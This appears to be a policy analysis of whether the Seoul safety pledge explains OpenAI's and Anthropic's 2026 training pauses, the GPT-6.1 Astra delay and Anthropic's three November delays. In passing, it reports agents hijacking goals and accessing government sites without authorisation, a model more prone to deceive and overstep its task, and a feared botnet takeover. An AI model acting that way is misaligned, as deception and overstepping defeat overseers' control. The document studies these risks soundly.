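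Both companies lost training time to these pauses, but they were responding to bad behaviour that had already happened, and neither announced that a model had crossed a threshold. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His complaint also counts against crediting the pledge for the pauses, because if a promise made in advance had caused them, outsiders should have been able to predict at least roughly when they would come.

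More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had by then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal regardless of their instructions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

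Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and that democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. But he added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He was asking for more time between models, while the pledge commits companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks cannot be mitigated.

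OpenAI stopped again later that month, pausing the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A week later, on 28 September, it held back a model that was almost ready for release.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to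 overstep its task.

Of the cases so far, this one looks most like the pledge being applied. OpenAI found its model not safe enough and gave up a launch planned for October. But Jain's reasons concerned the model's tendencies rather than the capabilities that OpenAI's published thresholds cover, and she did not say what standard the model had failed to meet. Deceptive behaviour can make a capable model more dangerous, so OpenAI may have concluded that the overall risk was too high, but outsiders cannot check this against any number or definition.

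It is also unclear whether the decision was final. Beaumont calls it a delay, while Jackson writes that OpenAI scrapped the release. The announcement came a week after the training pause and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so OpenAI had several reasons to look careful, but it may well have acted mainly because its researchers were worried. Jackson gives the company credit for that, but argues that no private company should decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

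### November 2026: Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he disclosed three separate delays:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers.
- It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company tested it further and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
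- It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

News reports partly conflated these delays. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, but CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats it as a delay to a public release, and Nolan's headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), also refers to a release. The difference matters for the pledge because the first delay concerns the deployment of existing models, while the third concerns the development of a new one.

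The release pause fits the pledge best. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic judged a mitigation inadequate and held models back, which meets the second condition fairly well, and the third too. He did not say there which threshold the models had crossed. Since misuse classifiers mainly guard against people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, the models had probably reached one of Anthropic's misuse thresholds, but that is a guess.

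The signatories in Seoul never made clear whether "deploy" includes use by a company's own staff. With the internal delay, Anthropic acted as though a model could be too risky for its staff to use freely. It still allowed limited use, so this was another restriction and not a refusal to deploy the model.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed training because it judged that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, mainly better protection of the models' weights. He said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. More than 100 technical employees were moving from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had moved in recent months.

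The new model did not exist yet, so it had not crossed a threshold. But a company that takes the word "develop" in the pledge seriously should act at this stage. If Anthropic forecast that the model would need protections the company lacked, the delay meets the first two conditions in spirit. Anthropic has not published such a forecast in terms of a threshold.

### What the delays cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks in late 2026 brought about as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks at the old pace, which gives his claim some support.

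Anthropic did not stop its smaller research projects, though. Rojas quotes a footnote in which Amodei expected these to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, by Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model to estimate how much the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. Even with a slightly higher figure, postponing one training run by 42 days would delay those capabilities by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime.

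Lifland was more impressed by a less noticed promise in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland projected that if Anthropic did this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. Amodei recommends that lawmakers require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

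Ortutay reports that the company's shares, which had started trading only on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. But it does suggest that a company can announce a pause of this size without frightening its shareholders. The critics who expected investors to forbid any costly stop at least overstated their case, although a six-week delay is a small test of their argument.

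### What Amodei says about stopping altogether

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

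That sentence is a kind of promise, and it has no exception for competitors. But it applies only if Anthropic stops believing that AI can be built safely, which is a far more drastic conclusion than the pledge requires. Under the pledge, a company stops work on one model because that model's risks are above a threshold, and it can still believe that other models will be safe. Amodei gives no measure for when Anthropic would have lost its belief in safe AI, so nobody outside the company could tell when the condition had been met.

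Amodei does not mention the Seoul commitments in the essay's introduction or in the passage about the training delay. The voluntary agreement he names in the introduction is the White House accord of September 2026. Ortutay, Nolan and Lotz (2026) do not mention the Seoul commitments in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* either. If Anthropic had held back its models because of the Seoul pledge, Amodei's essay would have been an obvious place to say so, since he was defending the company's record of keeping to its mission even when that required sacrifices.

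People mostly debated whether the delay was real and whether it was enough. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a trick like that after such a public statement. A third pointed out that moving researchers away from building models also set Anthropic back, and that OpenAI had been slowed about as much that autumn by its own safety problems.

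The last point bears on the third condition, because a company loses less by delaying when a rival is also delayed. Kaplan objected in February that competitors would race ahead if Anthropic stopped alone, but by November its main competitor had paused twice.

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time for an agreement with China. He thought getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, longer than any single country's lead allows. Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argued that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes does not. In other cases, he added, circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders cannot easily see, which is why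 the fourth condition is so hard to judge.

### The pledge at work, or an ordinary pause?

| Case | Did a model cross a threshold? | Did the company judge its mitigations insufficient? | Did it hold the model back at a cost? | Was the promise the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule it out | No | No | Does not arise |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking, summer 2025 | OpenAI assumed so as a precaution | No | No | Does not arise |
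| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unclear | Only for general release | Partly | Probably not |
| Training pauses, summer 2026 | Neither company said so | Yes, for some training | Yes, for weeks | Incidents were the stated reason |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Anthropic's release pause, autumn 2026 | Probably, but unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Anthropic's limit on internal use, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, for full use | Partly | Unknown |
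| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | No model existed yet | Yes | Yes, though it can recover some of the time | Unknown |

The delays of autumn 2026 all look like ordinary pauses. Anthropic would release its models once the classifiers improved and start training once it was satisfied with its security. This does not by itself rule out that the pledge caused the delays, because a signatory that took it seriously would have behaved in much the same way.

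There is no sign that the pledge changed the companies' decisions. Without it, Anthropic would still have had its scaling policy, even though it gave up the policy's unilateral pause in February. Both companies would still have had frightening incidents, worried employees and a government asking questions. They would probably have made the same decisions.

Anthropic may also have planned to slow down regardless of any promise. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted the day before Amodei's essay, argues that the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. It calls this a bad strategy, partly because the lead would probably be less than a month. If that description is right, a delay in late 2026 is roughly what one would expect from Anthropic's own plans.

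The pledge could still have had an indirect effect. It required signatories to write safety frameworks, and companies with frameworks hire people to test models and build safeguards. Those people can then tell management that a classifier is not good enough. This is the best argument for giving the pledge some credit, but it is weak for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks are older than the pledge. It would be stronger for Amazon, Microsoft or Meta, which wrote theirs afterwards, but none of the delays here involved those companies.

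In a clearer case, the company would name the threshold, publish evidence that its safeguards had failed to bring the risk below it, and say that it was holding the model back to keep the promise it made in Seoul. A commercial explanation would be much less likely if a competitor released a similar model at the same time. Outside evaluators with access to the company's staff and data could also confirm the reasons for a delay, which are now mostly guesswork.

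### Later promises to governments

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, several leading developers made further voluntary commitments at governments' request. They agreed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. The New Delhi commitments do not include the Seoul pledge to hold back models whose risks cannot be mitigated, but they do not cancel it for companies that had already signed it.

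Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei writes that the accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Anthropic has already brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop.

Letting in evaluators is a weaker commitment than the pledge in one respect, because it does not require a company to withhold a model. It could be stronger on checking, which the signatories in Seoul left almost entirely to themselves. An evaluator can report that a company ignored its own stopping rule, but only if the rule is clear enough to show when it has been broken. Such a report would add little if the company's framework says only that it "may" delay a dangerous model.

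The nearest successor to the Seoul clause is a law proposed by Amodei. According to Ortutay, it would stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. CyberScoop reports that he prefers this to limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research, because a conditional ban gives them a reason to build safer technology. He suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is warranted.

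Lifland would rather limit computing power, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to determine whether a particular model is safe enough. He expects people to dispute the decisions whatever procedure the government adopts. But he agrees that the government should be able to block a model, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.
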